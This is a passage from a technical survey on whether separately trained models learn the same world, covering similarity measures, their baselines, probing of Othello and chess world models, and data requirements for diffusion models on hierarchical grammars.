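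This correction assumes that all questions are equally hard and that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Suppose two models never fail on half the questions and fail on 20% of the other half. Each model's error rate is 10%, so the formula predicts that both will be wrong on 1% of questions. Even with independent errors, they will both be wrong on 2%, and $\kappa$ will count the extra 1% as shared error. In a known world, the experimenter can train many models on separate samples, estimate how often each wrong answer comes up in each context, and calculate $c$ from those rates. That baseline includes any learner bias, so any agreement above it comes from the shared sample.

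### Estimating error from disagreement

Researchers who have no answer key would like to infer error rates from how often models disagree. The near-equality of the two rates that Jiang and colleagues observed in image classifiers follows from a property called calibration. Suppose a researcher trains many networks with different seeds to tell cats from dogs, and counts their answers as votes. The vote is calibrated if, among all pictures that a share $q$ of the networks call a cat, a share $q$ really are cats. On these pictures, two networks picked at random disagree with probability

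$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

A single network is wrong if the picture is a cat and it answers "dog", which has probability $q(1-q)$, or if the picture is a dog and it answers "cat", which has probability $(1-q)q$. These add up to $2q(1-q)$, the same as the disagreement rate. If 80% of the networks vote for "cat", both rates are 32%. The two rates must match on average over the pictures with the same vote, but they can differ on any single picture.

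Jiang and colleagues tested whether the disagreement rate between two networks can estimate their error rate. They trained 100 networks per condition, each on 10,000 small photographs in ten classes. The networks were wrong on about 34% of new photographs. Pairs trained on separate photographs disagreed on about 35%, and pairs that differed only in their starting weights or data order disagreed on 30–31%. Disagreement therefore slightly underestimated error when the networks had learned from the same photographs.

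The estimate becomes unreliable when the vote is poorly calibrated. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, trained 25 networks on the same collection of photographs, then tested them on new photographs from that collection and on a set that included pictures from another source. In both tests calibration worsened as disagreement increased, and it was worse overall on the second set. They also point out that the method is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires the right labels, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly. But the gap between error and disagreement levelled off in their experiment while calibration kept getting worse, so the estimate worked better than the theory would predict.

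The estimate would do much worse in the worked example with two continuations. Models trained on one sample never disagreed there, so their estimated error rate would be zero. The biased models with the largest samples would get an estimate close to zero, although they were almost always wrong. The estimate also would not detect a selection effect, because if the test questions come from the same process as the training data, a vote can be perfectly calibrated for that process while every model is wrong about the world.

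### Comparing representations

Two models can encode the same facts in different activations, so comparing their activations one by one makes little sense. Let $X$ be a table with a row for each of $n$ inputs and a column for each of the first model's activations, and let $Y$ be the same for the second model. After subtracting each column's mean, the researcher can compute the linear form of centred kernel alignment (CKA):

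$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA measures the extent to which the same pairs of inputs have similar representations in both models. It is 1 if one representation is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other.

CKA gives little weight to facts that a model encodes weakly. Suppose one model places four board positions at the corners of a square, $(\pm1, \pm1)$, with one fact on each axis, and a second model encodes only the first fact. Their CKA is 0.71. If the first model's positions are at $(\pm3, \pm1)$ instead, CKA rises to 0.99, even though the second model still does not encode the second fact.

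Nearest-neighbour overlap is the measure that Huh and colleagues used to compare pictures with their captions. For each input $i$, the researcher finds the $k$ closest inputs in each model, $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$, and averages the share that they have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

If the two cities closest to Paris are Brussels and London in one model but Brussels and Geneva in another, the overlap for Paris is 0.5. This measure ignores distances and anything beyond the immediate neighbourhood. A model could put Europe and Asia on the wrong sides of each other and still preserve nearly every city's neighbours. Adding inputs without changing $k$ also lowers the score, because each input then has more candidates for its nearest neighbours. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues therefore set $k$ to 0.4% of the number of images in each of their comparisons.

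The Procrustes distance measures what is left after the best possible rotation $R$ of one model's space onto the other's (reflections count as rotations here):

$$\min_{R}\ \lVert X - YR\rVert_F.$$

The Procrustes distance ignores orientation, so it is zero if one model's map of the world is a quarter-turn of another's. But it also penalises differences of scale that may not matter. If one model puts four cities at $(\pm1,\pm1)$ and the other puts them at $(\pm2,\pm1)$, even the best rotation leaves every city one unit from its counterpart. A linear probe could read either map equally well, because it can undo the stretching.

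The fourth method is to train a probe on one model and apply it to another. This normally requires a mapping between the two models' activations. Suppose a positive activation means "black disc" in one Othello model and "white disc" in another. A probe trained on the first would misclassify every disc in the second unless a mapping reversed the sign.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested whether probes for 14 chest X-ray findings transfer between 18 publicly available medical image models. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with the finding above a random one without it. When they moved probes directly between models with equal numbers of activations, the average score was 0.506, about the 0.5 expected from guessing. After they fitted a linear mapping between the models on 4,096 unlabelled X-rays, the probes kept 98.7% of their original score on average. Yet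 pairs of these models shared, on average, only 9.1% of an X-ray's ten nearest neighbours. Someone who measured only this overlap would probably have thought that the models had learned very different things.

A transferred probe tests only the fact it was trained to read, not how the rest of the representation is arranged. The mapping may also account for some of the probe's success. Li and colleagues' probes read most squares correctly even in an untrained Othello model, so the experimenter should also transfer probes to an untrained model.

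The choice of measure can change which models look most alike. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues ranked all 153 pairs of the public models by nearest-neighbour overlap and by other measures, separately for five kinds of medical image. The nearest-neighbour ranking had a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.86 with the linear CKA ranking, but only −0.02 to 0.38 with the Procrustes distance ranking.

### Similar outputs with different representations

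Many classifiers and language models turn an input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, have a vector $g(y)$ for each possible answer $y$, and give that answer a probability proportional to $\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))$. Stretching all the input vectors and shrinking the answer vectors to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged. By an established theorem, if the vectors use every available dimension, two such models with exactly the same predictions have the same final representation $f(x)$, up to an invertible linear transformation.

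Nielsen and Marconato constructed pairs of models to prove that this conclusion can fail when predictions are nearly identical. In each model, the answer vectors point in different directions from a centre. One model has the vector for "truck" between those for "automobile" and "ship", while the other has the vectors in a different order. In both models, each input vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector for its own answer. As the answer vectors get longer, both models give almost all the probability to the same answer, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them approaches zero. The input vectors stay fixed throughout, and no linear transformation turns one model's arrangement into the other's.

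The researchers simulated such a pair and lengthened the arrows from 3 to 18 units. The divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the similarity between the representations never exceeded 0.001. They measured similarity by mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when each representation is a linear transformation of the other and near 0 when the two are not linearly related.

They found a similar rearrangement in two image classifiers trained in the same way. One represented trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other between automobiles and horses. Their losses on test images were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, and the canonical correlation was 0.55. But the divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, far from zero. The pair shows that equally good models can have different representations, but not that models with nearly identical predictions often do.

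Nielsen and Marconato also defined a stricter distance between predictions, based on how differences in log-probability vary across inputs and answers. They measured the dissimilarity of representations on their own scale, where 0 means equivalent. If this stricter distance is at most $\epsilon$ and the representations have $M$ dimensions, their dissimilarity is at most $2M\epsilon$.

They tested the relationship in a small world with known rules, where each input is a random point in the plane and its label depends only on its angle from the centre. They trained 20 networks with different seeds at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those with accuracy above 90%. Wider networks had more similar predictions, as measured by the new distance, and more similar representations, and they varied less on both measures. Because the representations were two-dimensional, the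 theorem gives a guarantee only when the distance is below 0.25, but the trend also held at larger distances. The experiment compared seeds and widths but did not isolate the effect of the training sample. All the networks were trained on the same task, so the greater similarity of wide networks comes from the learner, in line with Huh and colleagues' capacity hypothesis.

A simpler distance uses the logits, which are the scores $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ before the model converts them to probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved that a small average squared difference in logits guarantees linearly similar representations, on a scale set by how much the logits vary. A small Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a much weaker guarantee. If neither model ever gives any answer a probability below $\tau$, which must be less than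 1/3, then

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}}.$$

With $\tau = 0.001$, the multiplier is about 191,000. Even a divergence of 0.0001 would then allow a squared logit distance of 19.

The choice of distance matters in worlds with strict rules. Two excellent Othello models might assign probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion to the same illegal move. This difference would hardly affect the Hellinger distance between the models, but their log-probabilities would differ by about 7. Logit distance would therefore mostly measure how firmly each model rules out illegal moves. It is better suited to a world like Feder and Urbanke's coins, where no outcome is nearly impossible. Both sets of theorems cover only the final representation, so they offer no guarantee about earlier layers.

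### Mismatched inputs

The researcher can estimate the score that unrelated representations would get by shuffling the rows of one table, so that each input in the first model is paired with a random input in the second. The expected nearest-neighbour overlap is then $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours and $n$ inputs, or 0.4% when $k = 10$ and $n = 2{,}500$.

For CKA the baseline can be much higher. If two unrelated models each have $d$ independent, equally strong random activations, their expected CKA on $n$ inputs is about $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.5 for 1,000 activations and 1,000 inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that this inflation makes wider models look more alike. Depth can also inflate scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give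 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

Their solution is to shuffle the inputs many times and find a threshold $t$ that few of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is zero if the real score $s$ is below the threshold, and otherwise

$$\frac{s-t}{1-t}.$$

When scores are rescaled so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1, a CKA of 0.55 with a threshold of 0.52 becomes 0.06. If the researcher reports the highest score across layers, each shuffled score must also be the highest across layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies each shuffle to every layer at once, then takes the maximum.

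When Gröger and colleagues used calibrated measures to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis on vision and language models, the convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. Neighbourhoods still matched significantly better than chance, but the distances within them did not. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that models converge on which things are close to each other, but not on a common overall geometry.

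### Untrained models

Shuffling removes all similarity between matching inputs, including similarity that the models did not have to learn. Two nearly identical pictures will usually have similar representations even in a network with random weights. A second baseline therefore uses untrained models and leaves the inputs correctly paired.

On chest X-rays, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that the public models shared 9.1% of nearest neighbours with one another and 3.6%, about 40% as many, with an untrained network. Chance was 0.4%. How much the models agreed about an X-ray depended more on its source collection and the direction of the view than on the medical findings, so shared neighbours need not reflect the facts that interest the researcher.

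The equivalent problem in Othello is game length. Two models might treat late positions as similar just because their move lists are long. The experimenter can test for this by shuffling positions only among those with the same number of moves. Any similarity that remains after this shuffle isn't evidence that the models agree about the board.

### A positive control

An experimenter also needs to know whether a measure can detect shared structure when it exists. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour overlap on synthetic data with a known amount of shared structure. They used 500 inputs and ten neighbours, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.020.

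First they made pairs of artificial representations without training any models. Each representation was the sum of two random parts, one common to the pair and weighted by the dose, the other private and weighted by one minus the dose. The overlap was 0.020 at dose 0, 0.023 at 0.2, 0.106 at 0.4, 0.448 at 0.6, 0.774 at 0.8 and 1 at dose 1. The steep rise in the middle makes sense because squared distances depend on the squares of the weights. If the two parts are equally large before weighting, the common part accounts for 31% of the squared distance between two inputs at dose 0.4 and 69% at dose 0.6.

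They then repeated the test with pairs of small networks trained to reconstruct their inputs. Each network's training data came from a process that mixed a block of structure shared by the pair with a block private to that network, again weighted by the dose. Both networks then processed the same test inputs, which contained the shared block and both private blocks.

| Dose of shared structure | Trained pairs | Untrained pairs |
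|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 0.023–0.035 | 0.045–0.048 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.455–0.691 | 0.062–0.160 |

At dose 0 the trained pairs scored 0.035, the top of the range in the first row, so raising the dose to 0.4 did not increase the overlap. A researcher who measured 0.03 in this setting could not tell whether the networks had nothing in common or had a substantial shared component in their training data. The measure responds strongly to large doses but does not detect small or moderate ones.

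The trained pairs also scored lower than the untrained pairs at these doses, probably because each trained network learned to represent its own private block and neglect the other's, while untrained networks responded to everything in the test inputs. A score below the untrained baseline therefore does not show that two models share nothing. The control passed the rule the researchers set in advance, but that rule required a clear increase by dose 1, not detection of small doses. Even at dose 1, where both networks learned from the same process, the overlap was only 0.691.

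These thresholds apply to small networks and 500 inputs, and may differ for Othello or X-ray models. The experimenter should repeat the control with the same architecture, number of inputs and number of neighbours as the main experiment, and include several doses between 0.4 and 0.6, where the measure begins to respond.

Low overlap can also result from the training task. In another of the study's synthetic experiments, pairs of networks trained on separate samples of 2,000 examples from one known process, which combined 32 dimensions of signal with 128 of distraction. Two networks that learned to reconstruct the examples shared 38% to 63% of nearest neighbours, depending on the strength of the signal. Two that learned to sort the examples into ten classes shared only 12% to 39%, even when the signal determined the class completely. This is likely because sorting rewards a network only for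 the parts of the signal that separate the classes, and doesn't constrain how it arranges everything else. The researchers did not train two networks on the same sample, so the experiment can't show how much a shared sample would have increased the overlap.

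## Results from Othello and chess

Several teams have studied Othello models using two collections of games that Li and colleagues assembled. The human collection holds tournament games from two websites, 140,526 by their count and 132,588 in the version that Yuan and Søgaard used. The generated collection holds 23,796,010 games of random legal moves, 20 million of them for training. Li and colleagues trained a network on each collection and shared the weights, and some later teams examined those networks instead of training their own. Matching findings from different teams may therefore come from the same network, in which case they are not independent confirmations.

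### Finding the board inside a model

Li and colleagues first looked for the board with linear probes, which only add up weighted activations. These misclassified at least 20% of squares in the trained networks, not much better than about 27% in an untrained one. The board seemed to be either missing or stored in a complicated form. They needed probes with an extra layer to reach the 1.7% error rate for the network trained on random games.

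Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation of the board in the network that Li and colleagues had trained. Their probes predicted whether a disc belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), instead of whether it was black or white. Because the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe for colour would have to reverse itself every turn. With the new labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for the old labels and 62% for guessing whatever usually occupies that square at that point in the game. Anyone comparing two such networks with linear colour probes would have concluded that neither represented much of the board.

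The probe might read the board from activations that play no part in choosing moves. To test this, both teams altered the activations so that the probe read one square differently, then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues did this by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, and the network's predictions then contained 0.10 errors per position on average, against 2.72 without the change. Li and colleagues' version, with a more complicated probe, worked about as well, even on boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors against 2.59). A network that had only memorised common sequences of moves would be unlikely to respond correctly to those boards.

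The test without C5 openings also counts against memorisation of whole games. However, Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the same boards may have appeared in training, because different move orders can lead to the same position.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* adds that the network seems to hold only one linear copy of the board, at least in the layer the researchers examined. They erased the directions their probes used and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the rate expected from guessing among three answers.

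The results above describe single networks. *MetaOthello* (2026) covers models trained on altered versions of the game, some on one version and some on a mixture. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" worked in all of them, though less well in the models trained on a mixture. Linear encoding of the board therefore recurs across training runs, but two models that share it could still use different directions for the same square or misread different squares.

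### Seven architectures

Yuan and Søgaard made the broadest comparison of architectures. They trained GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 on samples of different sizes and counted how often each model's top choice was an illegal move. The table gives the range of error rates across the seven models when they had no earlier training on human language.

| Training games | Illegal moves, tournament games | Illegal moves, random games |
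|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20.9–49.8% | 35.6–73.6% |
| 20,000 | 4.8–17.7% | 23.7–37.8% |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6–21.2% |
| 2 million | – | 7.7–16.3% |
| Full collection | 3.6–5.7% | below 0.1% |

No family of architectures was consistently best. Models pretrained on human text usually did worse on small samples. After training on 2,000 random games, GPT-2 made illegal moves 74.4% of the time with pretraining and 49.2% without it. Error rates for models trained on the full collection of random games rose to between 2.8% and 5.5% when the models had to produce two moves in a row.

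To test for shared representations, Yuan and Søgaard made a separate comparison of two models' last-layer activations at each step of the same games. They used 1,000 games to fit a Procrustes rotation from one model's space to the other's, then measured the cosine similarity of the matched activations, where 100% means identical directions. They also tried a method that starts without being given the matching pairs of activations. A second network is trained to identify which model an activation came from, and training adjusts the mapping until the network no longer can. Across seven pairs of models, both methods and both kinds of game, the 28 scores ran from 69.2% to 97.2%. The researchers concluded that the models "converge on shared knowledge and representations".

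The scores don't support such a strong conclusion, because all the models in the comparison had trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, models with that much training made illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time, so they did not share a full grasp of the rules. The scores also don't seem to depend on how well the models play. Models trained on tournament games made about half as many illegal moves as models trained on random games, with each kind tested on its own kind of game, but both had an average score of 82% with known matches.

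The scores also lack an untrained baseline, and cosine similarity can be high for trivial reasons. Suppose that in each of two models, one component is the same for all positions and makes up 80% of the squared length of every activation. A rotation that lines up these components will produce a similarity of about 80%, even if everything that varies between positions is unrelated. Subtracting each model's average activation first would prevent this, but Yuan and Søgaard don't describe doing this. Game length may also have raised the scores, since their plots of a single game show different models' activations following similar paths over its 60 steps.

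The missing baseline matters more for the LLaMA-2 and Mistral results, because the researchers trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and kept the rest of each model fixed. If they did the same in the versions without language training, most of the weights in those networks were still random.

Yuan and Søgaard don't describe any pair of models trained on separate samples, so we can't tell from the alignment scores how much of the agreement comes from Othello's rules and how much from quirks of the 20,000 games the models share. The full collection of 20 million random games could be split into 1,000 separate samples of that size, which would be enough to test this. The near-perfect models trained on the full collection would also be worth aligning, because their low error rates are much better evidence of a common world than the alignment scores are.

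### One board in several languages

In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) found that even a single network can encode the same board in different ways. They invented "languages" for Othello, each with its own token for every square, and trained one model on games in two languages. They then trained a probe on activations from games in one language and applied it to games in the other, without fitting a mapping between the two sets of activations.

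When two languages shared no tokens, the transferred probes classified 47% to 53% of squares correctly, about what they would score by calling every square empty. With four shared tokens, accuracy reached 97% for all three types of language pair. When the researchers trained a model on 20 languages, the languages fell into clusters, and probes transferred well only within a cluster.

Some transferred probes produced a nearly perfect board with black and white swapped. Hua and colleagues counted these as successes because the swapped board contains the same information. The experiment compared languages within one model. Separately trained models have even less to make their encodings match, so a failed transfer between them would be weak evidence that they had learned different boards.

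### Random games and expert games

A model can propose mostly legal moves despite large gaps in what it has learned. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that gives every column a probability of 1/7 will propose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns rarely fill before the end. Two such models would agree perfectly without either keeping track of the board.

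They therefore tested longer continuations, counting a continuation as accepted if the model gave every move in it a probability above 1%. In the compression test, two different sequences of moves lead to the same board, and the model should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, two sequences lead to different boards, and the model should accept a continuation that is legal on only one board only after the sequence that leads to that board. They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the model's move with a random legal one and checking whether the rest of the game stayed legal.

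Their Othello results come from the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained:

| Network | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Legal games, 1% detours | Legal games, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Tournament games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 66% | 5% |
| Random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% |

Without detours, both trained networks completed every game legally. At a detour rate of 1%, about 55% of 60-move games should contain no detours, so the tournament network must have failed to complete roughly three-quarters of the remaining games legally.

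This looks like a strong selection effect, since experts seldom reach the positions that random moves create. But the tournament network was also trained on far fewer games. The 1% threshold complicates the other two tests because it treats low probabilities for legal moves that experts almost never play as predictions that those moves are illegal. A model that predicted expert play perfectly would therefore lose points. The detour test avoids this problem because it checks only whether the model's top choice is legal.

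The same study has better evidence from taxi routes in Manhattan, where the street map is the world. Vafa and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million shortest paths, 31 million shortest paths with random disturbances to mimic traffic, and 91 million random walks. Distinction recall was 0.20, 0.24 and 1.00, respectively. Sample size alone is unlikely to explain these results, because recall barely rose with a tenfold increase in data while the routes stayed efficient, then reached its maximum with a further threefold increase and the switch to random walks. With 10% random detours, the model trained on shortest paths completed 8% of routes legally, while the one trained on random walks completed all of them.

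Selection also affects which parts of the board a model uses. Li and colleagues changed one square at a time in their networks' internal boards and measured the effect on the top-ranked move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. In the tournament network, many other squares also mattered, which makes sense if it had learned some strategy.

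### Chess models under attack

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets held random games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The others held 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the chess program Stockfish, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. One objective was ordinary next-token prediction. Another spread the target evenly over the legal choices instead of rewarding only the move played. The other two added a board probe trained together with the model.

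In ordinary test games, the models trained on the three largest datasets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity asked whether any of these models was sound, meaning that its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. One illegal choice after such a sequence shows that a model is unsound. A sound model doesn't have to consider every legal move, and could always play the same one in a given position.

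To find counterexamples, they had an adversary play White against the model, always with legal moves, from 1,000 openings taken from the model's own training data. Their strongest adversary examines each legal move and picks the one after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. It succeeded from at least 97% of openings against all 12 models trained on random games. Against the Lichess model with ordinary training it succeeded from about 39%. None of the 24 models was sound. (Success includes cases where the model wrongly declares the game over. For the ordinary model trained on 10 million random games, these made up about half.)

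The Lichess model's relative success depended partly on familiar openings. When Balogh and Jelasity started games from random legal positions instead, the strongest adversary's success rate rose to 0.667 after 20 random moves, 0.785 after 40 and 0.864 after 60. The success rate of an opponent that moved at random also rose, from 0.107 to 0.495. They attribute the model's earlier robustness to its tendency to steer play towards the kind of game it had trained on.

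A selection effect probably explains some of this rise, but random positions may also be harder to play legally. The ordinary model trained on 10 million random games had seen only such positions in training, yet it lost to the strongest adversary from 97% of its openings and to the random opponent from 67%. The attack results therefore don't show that models learn the rules of chess better from random games than from human games. The results from the two datasets of 500,000 games don't show this either. The ordinary models trained on them chose legal moves about equally often in their own test games, 96.3% of the time for random play and 96.4% for high-quality play.

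Changing the training objective gives clearer evidence of selection. Balogh and Jelasity compared the moves to which each model gave at least 1% probability with the legal moves. For ordinary models, the match was worse after training on human or Stockfish games than on random games, but it improved when the training target covered all legal moves. The games were the same under both targets, so much of the mismatch must have come from learning which legal moves players prefer.

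### A board or a collection of local rules

The interventions, the single linear copy of the board and the compression score of 0.98 are good evidence that the Othello network trained on random games holds a board state and uses it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, suggests that such a network computes the board state by combining many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, instead of following one compact procedure.

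One such rule is roughly that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors. The researchers also found 610 neurons that each detect a set of disc patterns making one particular move legal, with an accuracy score (F1) above 0.99. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in three of the eight layers covered about three-quarters of them. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps because corners and edges are rarely playable early in the game.

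Nanda and colleagues had also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct full board. It may use shortcuts late in the game, when most of the remaining empty squares are playable. But editing the network's internal representation of the board in late positions still changed the moves as expected, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network still uses that representation alongside any shortcuts.

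People who replied to the interim report question whether the model could have used a compact procedure. A person would work out the board by replaying up to 60 moves in order. A transformer with eight layers can't do this, because it cannot feed its finished board for one move into the calculation for the next. It has to perform many partial checks at once, so even a systematic method might look like a collection of unrelated rules. The researchers themselves do not rule out that the model uses a succinct algorithm alongside the rules.

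The chess models give more reason to doubt that a readable board controls the moves. Training a probe together with the model made the board almost perfectly readable on the large datasets but had a negligible effect on soundness. An adversary designed to confuse the probe was also weak. When it induced an illegal move in the ordinary Lichess model, the move was legal on the board the probe read only 19% of the time, so misreading the board can't explain most of these failures. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed board has little causal role. However, their probes read only the last layer, where the model may already have finished using the board, and unlike the Othello researchers, they did not edit the board in earlier layers.

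Agreement between models depends heavily on which local rules each network learns. Two networks could encode the same board and choose the same moves in ordinary positions, but have rules that fail in different positions. Their rules could also fail in the same positions, because of quirks in a shared training sample or a shared bias in how they learn. The interim report suggests that the remaining errors may fall on rare positions that the rules handle poorly, but leaves this for later work.

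### Whether different models fail in the same positions

None of these studies reports testing whether separately trained models make illegal moves in the same positions. Yuan and Søgaard give error rates for each model, but their alignment scores compare activations, not mistakes. Balogh and Jelasity repeated their attacks on 24 more models with the LLaMA architecture and found similar weaknesses, but compared success rates rather than individual positions.

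Models trained on random games made most of their errors on king moves, as did models whose training target included every legal move. Ordinary models trained on the large human and Stockfish datasets made most of their errors on pawn moves. So both the training data and the objective influence what kind of error a model makes.

Many of the GPT-2 models also became extremely unreliable just beyond move 150, especially those trained on large datasets with all legal choices as the target. The researchers had removed all games longer than 150 moves from every dataset. Some LLaMA models could still find legal moves beyond that point, probably because their architecture encodes position in the sequence differently. The shared weakness fairly clearly comes from a selection effect and a learner bias acting together, but it doesn't show whether two models would choose the same illegal move.

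A direct test in Othello would take little compute. An experimenter could give many models the same 10,000 random games, or about 600,000 positions, and record every illegal choice. Two models that each fail 30% of the time would fail together in about 54,000 positions if their errors were independent. Two models with Li and colleagues' error rate of 0.01% would each fail about 60 times, and independent errors would almost never coincide, so even a few shared failures would suggest that their errors were related. Some positions are harder for every model, so the experimenter would again have to compare pairs trained on the same sample with pairs trained on separate samples.

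## Results from artificial grammars and random processes

Unlike the Othello and chess studies, several studies of diffusion models have compared models trained on separate samples. A diffusion model generates data, usually pictures. In training, an algorithm adds random noise to each picture, and the network learns to predict the clean version. To make a new picture, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

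In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues trained pairs of diffusion models on separate sets of faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, then gave both models the same starting noise. When each set held 100 pictures or fewer, each model reproduced pictures from its own set, so the same noise produced two different people. With 1,000 pictures per set, the outputs still resembled training pictures but were distorted. With 100,000, the two models produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble any picture in either set.

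The best possible prediction for a noisy picture $y$ is $\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]$, the average of all the clean pictures $x$ that could have produced it, weighted by their probability. Nobody can compute this average for photographs of faces, so Kadkhodaie and colleagues could not measure how close their models came to it. Instead, they measured how much the models varied with the choice of training pictures and found almost no variance at 100,000 pictures. They define generalisation as near-zero variance and describe this definition as "agnostic to model bias".

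Sampling quirks are an unlikely reason for the agreement, since the two models shared no training pictures, but the result doesn't distinguish between the other possible causes. The models may have learned what faces look like, how photographers portray celebrities, or a simplification that their shared architecture favours.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for a learner bias using synthetic pictures for which they could approximate the best prediction. On pictures made of smooth regions with smooth outlines, the networks came close to that prediction. On pictures that vary in only a few ways, the networks kept some wave-like components that the best denoiser would remove. Two networks trained on separate sets of those pictures would probably agree on the unwanted components too.

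### A grammar with hidden levels

With an artificial grammar, researchers can run the same experiment and know the right answer. A probabilistic context-free grammar generates a string by starting from one symbol and repeatedly replacing symbols with groups of other symbols, according to rules with fixed probabilities. A reader sees only the letters of the finished string, not the intermediate symbols that produced them.

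The Random Hierarchy Model is a simple family of such grammars. It has $L$ levels of rules and $v$ possible symbols at each level. Each symbol has $m$ equally likely rules, and each rule replaces it with $s$ symbols from the level below. The experimenter picks the rules at random once and keeps them fixed. No two symbols can produce the same group of $s$ symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work backwards from a string without ambiguity.

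Here is a tiny example with two levels, three symbols per level, two rules per symbol and groups of two:

| Upper rules | Lower rules |
|---|---|
| A → pq or rp | p → xy or zz |
| B → qr or pr | q → yx or xz |
| C → rq or qp | r → zy or yy |

Starting from A, the program might choose pq, then replace p with zz and q with yx, which gives the string zzyx. There are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible strings. The string zzxy is not one of them because, although each of its pairs is legal, both come from p, and no upper rule produces pp. There are 36 strings that consist of two legal pairs, and 12 of those break an upper rule.

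The exact predictor uses both levels of rules. Suppose a string begins with zzx and the last letter is missing. Only p can become zz, and the upper rules allow only q or r after p. Of those two, only q can become a pair that starts with x, and that pair is xz, so the last letter must be z. A model that had learned the lower rules but not the upper ones would give y and z a probability of 50% each, because the lower rules allow both xy and xz.

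An algorithm called belief propagation does this reasoning for longer strings and for noisy ones, in which some letters may have changed at random. It works up the tree from the letters, calculating how well each possible hidden symbol would explain the letters below it. It then works back down, so that evidence from one part of the string affects the probabilities in every other part. The answer is exact because the tree has no loops. The calculation is also quick, even though the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. A diffusion model for strings has the same task of taking a noisy string and giving the probability of each original letter.

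### How many strings a model needs

The hidden symbols never appear in the training data, but a model can infer them from the symbols that do. In the tiny grammar, xy and zz both come from p, so the same pairs occur beside them with the same probabilities. A model can learn from these shared surroundings that the two are interchangeable. Once it treats them as the same symbol, it can learn patterns among the symbols one level up.

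Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, calculated how much data this takes. The relevant correlation is between one letter and a group of hidden symbols elsewhere in the string. If the two meet only at level $\ell$ of the tree, the correlation has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{v^3m^{\ell+2}}$. In a sample of $P$ strings, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about $1/\sqrt{v^2mP}$. The real correlation becomes detectable when the two are about equal:

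$$v^3m^{\ell+2} = v^2mP, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P = v\,m^{\ell+1}.$$

Each additional level multiplies the data needed by $m$. With 16 symbols, four rules per symbol and three levels, a model needs about $16\times4^4 = 4{,}096$ strings to learn the whole grammar. If each rule produces two symbols, the grammar has 262,144 possible strings, so the model needs about one in 64 of them.

The calculation ignores constant factors and assumes that a network learns a level as soon as the correlations become detectable. The researchers tested it on two-level grammars by measuring how many samples a model needed before half of its strings obeyed the top-level rules. This number grew roughly as $m^3$, as predicted. It grew at the same rate for a simple algorithm that used only the correlations to group interchangeable strings, which supports the explanation as well as the formula.

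### Agreement on a partly learned grammar

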